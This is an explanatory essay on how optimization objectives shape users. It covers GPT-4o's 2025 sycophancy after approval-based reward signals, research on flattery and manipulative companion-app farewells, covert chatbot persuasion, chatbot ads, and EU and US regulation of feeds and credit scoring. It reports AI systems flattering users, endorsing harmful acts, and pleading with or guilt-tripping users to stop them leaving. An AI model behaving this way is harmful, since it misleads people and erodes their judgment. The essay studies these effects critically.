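On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions."

OpenAI's reward combines many signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's written principles for model behavior. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

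Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal $S$ and 0.6 on the user-feedback signal $U$, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on $S$ and 0.9 on $U$. The total reward is $(1-w)S + wU$, where $w$ is the weight on user feedback.

| Weight on user feedback | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer wins once the weight passes 0.4, although the primary signal still favors the frank one. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI didn't publish its own.)

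Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used in launch decisions specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

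The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the company had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on a test of approval. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged corrections to its ranking objective by their effect on that same objective. The expert testers' unease was valuable because it didn't depend on those clicks.

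By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let interested users try some updates early, and block launches over personality or behavior problems even when the metrics looked good.

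In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret. It would help less if people remain satisfied with flattery, or if the flattery changes what satisfies them. (The section on testing takes up methods that penalize such shifts in preferences.)

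### Flattery and the willingness to apologize

The post-mortem covers how training on user approval produced flattery, but not how flattery affects people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined those effects in a study of 11 language models and 2,405 people.

They first gave the models 11,587 prompts, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps across three sets of prompts,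 not a relative increase. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the rates may not describe today's assistants.

The researchers then ran three experiments. In the first two, with about 800 people each, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel for which the forum had blamed them, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers had set up the model to be either sycophantic or not, and the sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

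| Effect of sycophantic replies, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
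| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's own quarrels were smaller, but willingness to repair the relationship still fell by half a point, or 10%. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel, about 75% of those who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. A letter written for researchers is closer to actual behavior than a rating is, but nobody checked whether the participants later reconciled.

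The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from critical replies making people more contrite. The researchers tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The first two experiments are stronger on this point, if we accept the forum's verdicts.

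Participants rated a reply more highly when told that a person had written it, but sycophancy affected their judgment just as much when they believed the reply came from an AI. Labeling answers as machine-written is therefore unlikely to protect people from this effect. A warm, humanlike style made no detectable difference to participants' judgment. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair," and those who thought their adviser more objective were more strongly affected.

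People who feel vindicated give an answer higher quality ratings, and if a company trains on those ratings, the next version of the model agrees with users more. The OpenAI case is evidence that training on approval increases flattery, and the experiments are evidence that flattery raises ratings and makes people less willing to apologize. Nobody has yet measured the whole loop in a commercial product.

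Some of the harm falls on the other person in a user's quarrel, who never rated the assistant's advice and may not get an apology. Lazar counts generative AI among the intermediaries that shape how people deal with each other, and advice about a quarrel is a good example.

### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer an artificial friend, partner or confidant. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what the apps do when a user tries to leave.

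In one study, GPT-4o played the user in short conversations with six popular apps, then said goodbye. Two coders classified 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, such as by pleading, making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

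To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, with the neutral farewell made plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

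| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

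The paper's headline finding is that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times. That figure seems to refer to the number of messages, which was close to zero to begin with. The most effective farewell kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average. Among 250 people who replied to a manipulative farewell, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many stayed mainly to be polite.

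Statistical tests suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger, with no sign that enjoyment explained the extra engagement. A log of messages would record an irritated user and a delighted one in the same way.

The hint about one more thing worked best and produced no detectable backlash. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. A company that chose its farewell messages by measuring time spent and cancellations would probably drop the pleading and keep the hint, without anyone deciding that it was acceptable to delay people who want to leave.

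The audit doesn't establish that the apps' farewells came about in this way. De Freitas and colleagues argue that some companies exploit the moment of goodbye, and the contrast with Flourish fits that view. But a language model can also learn clingy dialogue from fiction, and on three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters, which on Character.ai are created by users. The rates also don't follow the source of revenue very closely. Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika had no ads and more than twice Chai's rate.

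### Eight weeks of covert argument

Many people fear that an assistant could steer them more slowly, by nudging their opinions over months of ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

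The covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The study concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through a political argument. Such experiments do find large effects. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, randomly matched people with AI or human persuaders. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the AI moved views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but argues that no comparable effect has appeared in real politics.

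This is good evidence that a company could not easily shift public opinion by slipping arguments into everyday chats. Someone who mostly wants recipes and help with spreadsheets gives the chatbot few chances to do so. But the 1-point result reflects both how rarely the topic came up and how little each mention shifted opinion, so it is weaker evidence about subjects that people raise constantly, such as their health, work or marriages.

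The covert chatbot also argued against people's views, whereas approval training encourages a model to agree with them. A sycophantic model that agreed with both supporters and opponents of a policy might make each side more certain without changing average opinion. An experiment on the gradual effects of flattery would have to measure people's confidence and behavior as well as their average view.

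X's algorithm moved political opinion by 0.12 standard deviations in about seven weeks, over three times as much as the covert chatbot did in eight weeks. The comparison is rough because the studies measured opinions on different issues. But a feed can show people political content every day, whether or not they bring up politics.

Secrecy may still matter when people do discuss politics with a chatbot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Sound arguments from a chatbot with a hidden assignment fall somewhere in between. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which some participants saw the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions before the conversation.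 This disclosure weakened persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. Earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive on these issues, so disclosure had more persuasion to reduce than usual.

### Rules that a company writes on purpose

Chat assistants also influence people by refusing requests. While preparing that experiment, the researchers found a reply that began, "I can't help campaign for a particular tax policy," and then compared different approaches to tax. When a refusal like this follows a written rule, someone at the company chose the rule and can defend or change it. If the company publishes the rule, users can check the model's answers against it.

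GPT-4o flattered users even though OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. This happened because a written principle affects a model's training only through the rewards and examples that the company derives from it. Following the Model Spec was one of several considerations in training, and a strong enough approval signal could outweigh it, as in the example with the two answers.

The two kinds of influence call for different criticism. If a model refuses to discuss tax policy because of a rule, we can argue about the rule. Rewriting a rule won't help much when a model flatters people despite it, and the company has to find the training signal that causes the flattery. The two kinds are harder to separate in practice, because raters who like caution may teach a model to refuse more than its rules require. An unintended effect also comes to resemble a policy once the company knows about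 it and leaves it in place.

Lazar and Abiri question whether a company has the authority to impose its rules, and writing a rule down doesn't give it that authority. But people can at least dispute a published rule, while those who received GPT-4o's flattery may have taken it for an honest opinion.

### Advertising and time in the app

OpenAI began running ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which says they help pay for the free version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) quotes the company's finance chief putting the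 rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays. That rate may be a seasonal peak, but it is still only about $2.50 a year for each weekly user, which leaves OpenAI plenty of room to earn more from each of them.

According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a custom language model infers what a ChatGPT user wants from several turns of conversation, runs an auction among advertisers and places the sponsored message. A search engine would have to infer what the user wants from a few words.

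An ad next to a chatbot's answer influences users less than an answer that promotes the product. In the two experiments of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a real catalog. When a chatbot was free to promote sponsored titles in any way, 61.2% of participants picked one, well above the share when the sponsored books were only placed prominently. Active promotion still led many more people to choose sponsored books than placement did when the chatbot warned people about the promotion and labeled the books "Sponsored." Separating ads from answers therefore protects users more than a label does, and a company under pressure to raise revenue would have a reason to weaken that separation.

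Even if advertisers never influence an answer, ads can change which model a company prefers to release. A subscriber pays the same amount however long she chats, and each extra reply uses computing power the company has to pay for. But a longer conversation with a free user gives the company more chances to show ads. In its 2025 A/B tests, OpenAI already looked at usage patterns along with approval. If a company chooses between two versions of a model partly by how much people use them, it can favor the one that keeps people talking, even if no reward in training is based on time or money.

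Optimizing for approval, retention or sales can also lead to the same answer. Suppose a user asks whether she deserves an expensive vacation after a hard year. She would probably rate "yes" highest. That answer also leads to more questions about where to go, and it gives a travel company a reason to bid for the ad space below it.

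## What existing law lets regulators examine

Many laws already apply to lenders, insurers and platforms. Most concern how a company pursues its objective, such as whether it explains a refusal, keeps race out of a loan decision or asks before collecting data. Far fewer let regulators examine whether the objective itself is acceptable. The table roughly summarizes American and European law.

| What a regulator or court can ask | Credit scores | Monitored car insurance | Social media feeds |
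|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company explain its decision? | Yes | Partly | Only the main ranking criteria, in the EU |
| Did it discriminate? | Yes, though American enforcement has narrowed | Partly, under state law | Seldom |
| Did people consent? | Seldom | Yes | Partly, in the EU |
| Is the design harmful? | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, in the EU and lately in American courts |
| Is the objective acceptable? | No | Only through limits on what insurers may count | Barely, and only since 2026 |

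### Reasons for a refusal

American lenders' reason codes come from two 1970s laws, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision, and it can't withhold the reasons by saying its model is too complicated to explain.

If a lender's stated reason is that an applicant's balances are too high for her credit limits, she can check the balances and get a mistake corrected. A regulator can check that this was the actual reason. But the lender's duty to explain its decision gives neither of them grounds to argue that the ratio of balances to limits shouldn't count, or that it shouldn't count when it rose only because someone closed a spare card.

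The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. A company may make them only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed. The person can usually demand that a human review the result.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender draws strongly on that score. For years before that, it was unclear whether the bureau or the bank made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known bureau, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks decided, but a bank can't explain a score it didn't calculate. The ruling partly solves the problem of a shared standard that everyone denies responsibility for, because a bureau can no longer say that it only supplies a number if lenders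 draw strongly on its scores.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation has to contain. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. Dun & Bradstreet has to describe, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. It might do so by saying how far different data would have led to a different result. If it claims that this would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court has to see the material and weigh the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

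An explanation of that kind also works as advice, as an American reason code does. Someone who learns that she would have passed with one fewer change of address has a reason to stay where she is. Better explanations can therefore strengthen a company's normative power, even if disclosing the rule reduces the company's accuracy somewhat, as it did in the Nairobi experiment.

### Discrimination and the high-risk list

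The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also bans lenders from using race, sex, marital status, religion and several other characteristics. For decades, regulators also challenged neutral lending rules that had unequal results, known as disparate impact. Suppose a scoring model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. If another model would predict default equally well and approve 58% and 52%, a regulator could ask why the lender doesn't use it.

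That was probably the most searching question in American credit law, but even in asking it, the regulator accepted the lender's objective. The lender justified its formula as a way to predict default, and the regulator looked for a fairer way to predict it. A formula that put equal pressure on every group to keep unwanted cards open would have passed.

Federal regulators have since pulled back from disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give these cases low priority. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Act, proposed a rule stating that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact. Under that reading, a lender is liable only if it treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, including by deliberately using a stand-in for one.

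The EU's AI Act of 2024 looks more promising because it regulates the system as well as the individual decision. Its strictest duties, short of outright bans, apply to a list of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance. The list does not include car insurance, so an insurer could score drivers' braking in Europe without meeting those duties.

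Feeds aren't on the list either. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to include the recommender systems of the largest platforms, but the final text left them out. The list does include systems intended to influence how people vote, but that entry probably doesn't cover a feed that shifts votes as a by-product of keeping people scrolling.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses on this list. Providers will then have to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check their data and arrange for human oversight. They will also have to write down "what the system is designed to optimise for." An inspector could therefore read a credit scoring system's objective in a file, but the provider does not have to justify choosing that objective over alternatives there.

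In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, written when the AI Act was still a draft, the legal scholar Hildebrandt (2022) argued that recommender systems change users' preferences into whatever is profitable, and that EU law could relieve developers of the "perverse incentives" to build them that way. She thought of law as a choice architecture for companies, which changes the options of the people who design a system instead of giving users more settings. That is a good way to think about the problem, but part of her hope rested on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which ended up not covering feeds.

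### Consent and the off switch

Consent rules mostly concern data and, like the GM settlements, do not restrict the scoring itself. Credit bureaus hardly depend on consent, since American lenders report their customers' accounts without asking each customer.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let users choose a version of each recommender system that doesn't profile them. All platforms except those run by the smallest companies must disclose their main ranking criteria and why some matter more than others.

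On November 11, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Fairness Act. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would let adults turn off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. Examples include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily use. Parliament and the member states still have to agree. Fernandes and Palumbo point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and another on children are the first to put the term "addictive design" into the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

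The Commission considered turning these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies deliberately design and test. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies make the choice tedious and people blame the law. She notes that 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This figure excludes everyone who opposed action, so it doesn't measure public opinion.

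The X experiment gives another reason to have such features off from the start, since switching the algorithm off did not measurably change the opinions of people already using it.

An individual's choice also has little effect on what other people produce. A political party will keep writing for the ranked feed as long as most of its readers use it, so people who opt out of the feed still live in a country whose parties campaign to attract comments.

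### TikTok and the duty to assess risks

The DSA also requires the largest platforms, regardless of what users choose, to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks to public health, minors, elections and civic debate, and to take reasonable measures against them. Independent auditors check their compliance annually. Approved researchers can request internal data, and the Commission can demand documents and an explanation of how an algorithm works.

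In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for misleading check marks on accounts, an inadequate ad archive and obstacles to researchers. These were transparency failures. The case against TikTok, which the Commission opened on February 19, 2024, is a better test of whether the law can apply to the objective a platform optimizes.

On February 6, 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as minors' night-time use and how often people opened the app. The Commission also said that TikTok's screen-time reminders were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required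 time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system.

*Addictive design on online platforms*, by European Parliament researchers Negreiro and Anaç (2026), describes this as the first enforcement action aimed at a platform's harmful architecture instead of illegal content, data protection or competition. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The law firm Slaughter and May asked how platforms could comply while pursuing their legitimate commercial aim of attracting and engaging users.

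TikTok could fairly easily meet most of the Commission's February demands without changing what its recommender system optimizes. For example, it could end the infinite scroll and pause the app at midnight while still choosing every video by how long it expects the user to watch. The demand to adapt the recommender system is harder to reconcile with that objective, but in February the Commission left it vague.

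On November 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breached EU law. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can do harm when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. One official said the case was "addressing a business model," according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). Officials also called it the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations and, to their knowledge, the first anywhere.

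The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as clips titled "what I eat in a day." They argued that a video that is harmless alone can be damaging after hundreds like it. A rule about content can't prevent this harm because there is no offending video to remove. The investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos, along with TikTok's internal documents and data, with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They said they didn't need the exact algorithm.

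They also kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. Regulators evidently have the same problem as the lenders in Nairobi, because a company that knew how the Commission measures rabbit holes could improve its results without changing its feed much.

TikTok already had a way to learn how well its safeguards worked. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which described a control group of about 10% of users from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A regulator that can demand internal data can ask what the comparison showed.

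Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a metric for recommendations. These remedies come close to dictating what TikTok's recommendations optimize for. TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see.

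The legal basis for the Commission's complaint is narrower than the remedy. The Commission complains that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk to people's health, and viewing time matters because it contributes to that risk. If TikTok could keep ranking by viewing time without sending anyone hundreds of videos about dieting, the complaint would be much weaker. The DSA therefore lets regulators challenge an objective because of the harm it causes, but doesn't give them a general power to decide which objectives a platform may have.

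In principle, regulators could take the same route for politics, because the law's list of risks includes elections and civic debate. A regulator could have asked whether Facebook's ranking was making European parties more negative. But showing that a ranking changed what parties write would take years of posts and a good comparison, which is harder than testing a feed to see what it recommends.

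The TikTok findings are not final. IT-Online explains that TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and that the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission could issue a decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover only after these steps. The case is strong evidence of what the Commission thinks the DSA permits, but no court has yet confirmed that interpretation.

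### Writing an objective into law

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced on September 17, 2026, would also regulate ranking objectives directly, but only for users under 18. According to *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026), Article 10 would require platforms to give primary weight to what minors explicitly say they want. Recommendations based on implicit signals, such as how long someone watched a video, would be off by default. Platforms would also have to evaluate their systems by measures of quality, safety and mental health.

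The new proposal would build on the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the DSA. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls those guidelines the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals from explicit input such as stated preferences and survey answers. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the guidelines set out what platforms may do to comply, while the proposal would make some of those measures binding. The proposal would also cover games, AI companions and general chatbots, which mostly fall outside the DSA.

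The EU has a stronger constitutional basis for regulating design than for regulating content. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, explains that protecting children from unsuitable media was traditionally a matter for national governments because it meant judging individual films and programs by cultural standards. Recommender systems, notifications and rewards work in much the same way whatever content they deliver, so the EU can treat them as an internal market issue.

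Explicit preferences are a better guide to what people want, but people will still adapt to the ranking. If taps on an "interested" button decide who reaches an audience, creators will ask for taps. It is also unclear what counts as an explicit preference, since a comment or an "angry" click is deliberate but needn't be a request for more of the same. Feeds built on stated preferences might also contain fewer opposing views, as those of Milli and colleagues did, which a legislator might regret. A better objective would still reward some behavior over others, but an elected parliament would take part in choosing which.

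### American juries and state laws

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Lawyers for young users have therefore sued over how companies designed their products.

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report. The jury also found that the companies had failed to warn of the dangers. The plaintiff was a young woman who said the services had harmed her health. Ten jurors sided with her on every question and two sided with the companies, according to Good Morning America.

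Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports a $6 million verdict, half to compensate the plaintiff and half to punish the companies. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's was $1.8 million. These are small sums for either company, but many other young people have brought similar claims.

In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta is challenging the conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

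The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* quotes the state's attorney general on a later phase of the New Mexico trial.

The New Mexico case was about what Meta told people, so a more candid company might have avoided that liability without changing its feed. A company could likewise try to fix the failure to warn in Los Angeles by adding a warning. The finding of negligent design concerns the services themselves, because it means the companies should have built or run them with more care. But a jury decides only whether a company was careless toward one plaintiff, not what the company must change. The company has to work out whether the fault lay in the notifications, the scrolling or the objective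 behind them, though large enough damages might make it reconsider all three.

California and New York instead passed laws in 2024 restricting what both call addictive feeds, roughly those that select or rank posts using information about the user. The laws require platforms to get a parent's consent before showing these feeds to minors. New York's law takes effect only after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block California's feed restrictions as a whole, partly because whether a feed counts as protected speech depends on how it works. The court did block a requirement that platforms hide like counts from minors by default.

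In 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. But it expressly left open whether that protection extends to feeds that respond only to what users do online. A company that ranks purely by predicted engagement may therefore have a weaker constitutional defense than one whose owner promotes his favorite politicians. Nobody outside X knows how much of its feed's tilt is deliberate, but the company might have a stronger legal position if it acknowledged that the tilt expressed its own views.

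### Manipulation that nobody intended

Chat assistants and companion apps come under another part of the AI Act, a ban on manipulative AI that has applied since February 2, 2025. The ban covers any kind of AI system, including feeds and car insurance, but several things have to be true at once:

- The system uses subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques.
- These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
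- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting people's behavior, even if that wasn't the aim. But the word "purposefully" is hard to apply to steering that emerges from training. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can fall under the ban even if nobody meant it to manipulate, for example because it learned to game the human feedback it was trained on. The guidelines aren't binding, and courts may read the word more strictly.

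GPT-4o's flattery is close to the guidelines' example, but a regulator would have to prove significant harm. If flattery makes people slightly less willing to apologize, it could do a lot of damage over millions of quarrels, but it would be hard to find one user whose harm was clearly significant. A companion app that keeps people for another minute or so looks like an even weaker case.

Credit scores and open telematics programs fall outside the ban because they influence people through incentives that people know about. A borrower who keeps an old card open to protect her score is making an informed decision, and probably a sensible one, given how lenders will judge her. The ban protects people's ability to choose among their options, but much normative power lies in setting those options.

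The Digital Fairness Act would make manipulation easier to prove. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would forbid online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers," or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behavior. Nobody would have to prove that this was the interface's purpose. The DSA has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and exempts practices that existing consumer and privacy law covers. The new rule would apply to every business with an online interface.

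Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a "transactional decision," even if the user buys nothing. A companion app that delays a user's goodbye might then be distorting a decision that consumer law protects.

The proposal would do less about prices. Article 13 would forbid personalized pricing based on profiling if it is likely to cause harm, but only when the business knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The ban presumably would not protect a nurse who pays more because her shift ends at 2 a.m.

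### Why disclosure isn't enough

A simpler policy would be to make companies publish their objectives and let people draw their own conclusions. Users could avoid services whose aims they dislike, and journalists and researchers could check whether a company was telling the truth. Officials would not have to decide how much political anger or video watching is too much. Disclosure has also worked in at least one case, since some student borrowers seem to have paid their bills on time more often after looking at their credit scores.

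But disclosing that a system maximizes engagement doesn't stop it from doing so. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that feeds do harm even when they work as designed. Quick emotional reactions are easier to observe and predict than considered judgments, so a system that learns from behavior gets good at provoking them. Those reactions then become its next training data. This account is theoretical, and Lerman acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental health remains disputed. If the account is right, though, secrecy isn't the cause of the harms, and publishing the objective wouldn't stop the feedback loop.

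Publishing an algorithm doesn't by itself remove its influence. Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code on March 31, 2023, including weights that counted a likely reply as equal to 27 likely likes. In the experiment on X's algorithm, which began that July, the algorithm still changed the views of people who switched it on. This is only a rough test, since few of them can have read the code, and it doesn't show how well-informed users would react.

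Disclosure works better when people can use the information to get what they want. A borrower who learns that late payments hurt her score can pay on time, which protects her score and avoids late fees. But if a viewer learns that a feed is maximizing her viewing time, she can do little except resist it or leave, and she may lose touch with friends if she leaves.

Creators, publishers and parties can do much more with the information. If Facebook had published its ranking weights in January 2018, European parties could have immediately started writing posts to attract comments, without first having to work out the rule from their own results.

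## How to test whether an objective is governing its users

A company, a regulator or an outside researcher can check whether an objective is governing people by working through eight steps:

1. Name the objective and its proxies.
2. List what people could do to raise it.
3. Find out whether they can see the rule and whether they can leave.
4. Measure how much the system changes what they do.
5. Look at conduct that the metric ignores.
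6. Judge whether the change is acceptable, and who may decide that.
7. Choose a remedy.
8. Start again whenever the objective changes.

Suppose a website connects private tutors with families and earns a commission on every lesson. Its engineers notice that tutors who answer messages quickly get more bookings, so the site ranks them higher. Soon, tutors who depend on the site for their income are answering messages during dinner, although nobody at the company decided that tutors should always be on call.

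### The objective, the rule and the way out

To identify a company's objective, a reviewer needs the number its engineers compare when they choose between two versions of the ranking. On the tutoring site, that number is bookings, and reply speed is a proxy inside the formula. The site may say it helps families find the right teacher, but a stated aim is a poor guide to the objective. Records of past A/B tests are a good place to look, because they show which versions the company rejected and why. As Hardt and colleagues point out, an investigator can measure how much a company changes people's behavior without knowing what it optimizes. That helps when a company won't cooperate, but there are many behaviors to measure, and knowing the objective helps the investigator choose which to measure first.

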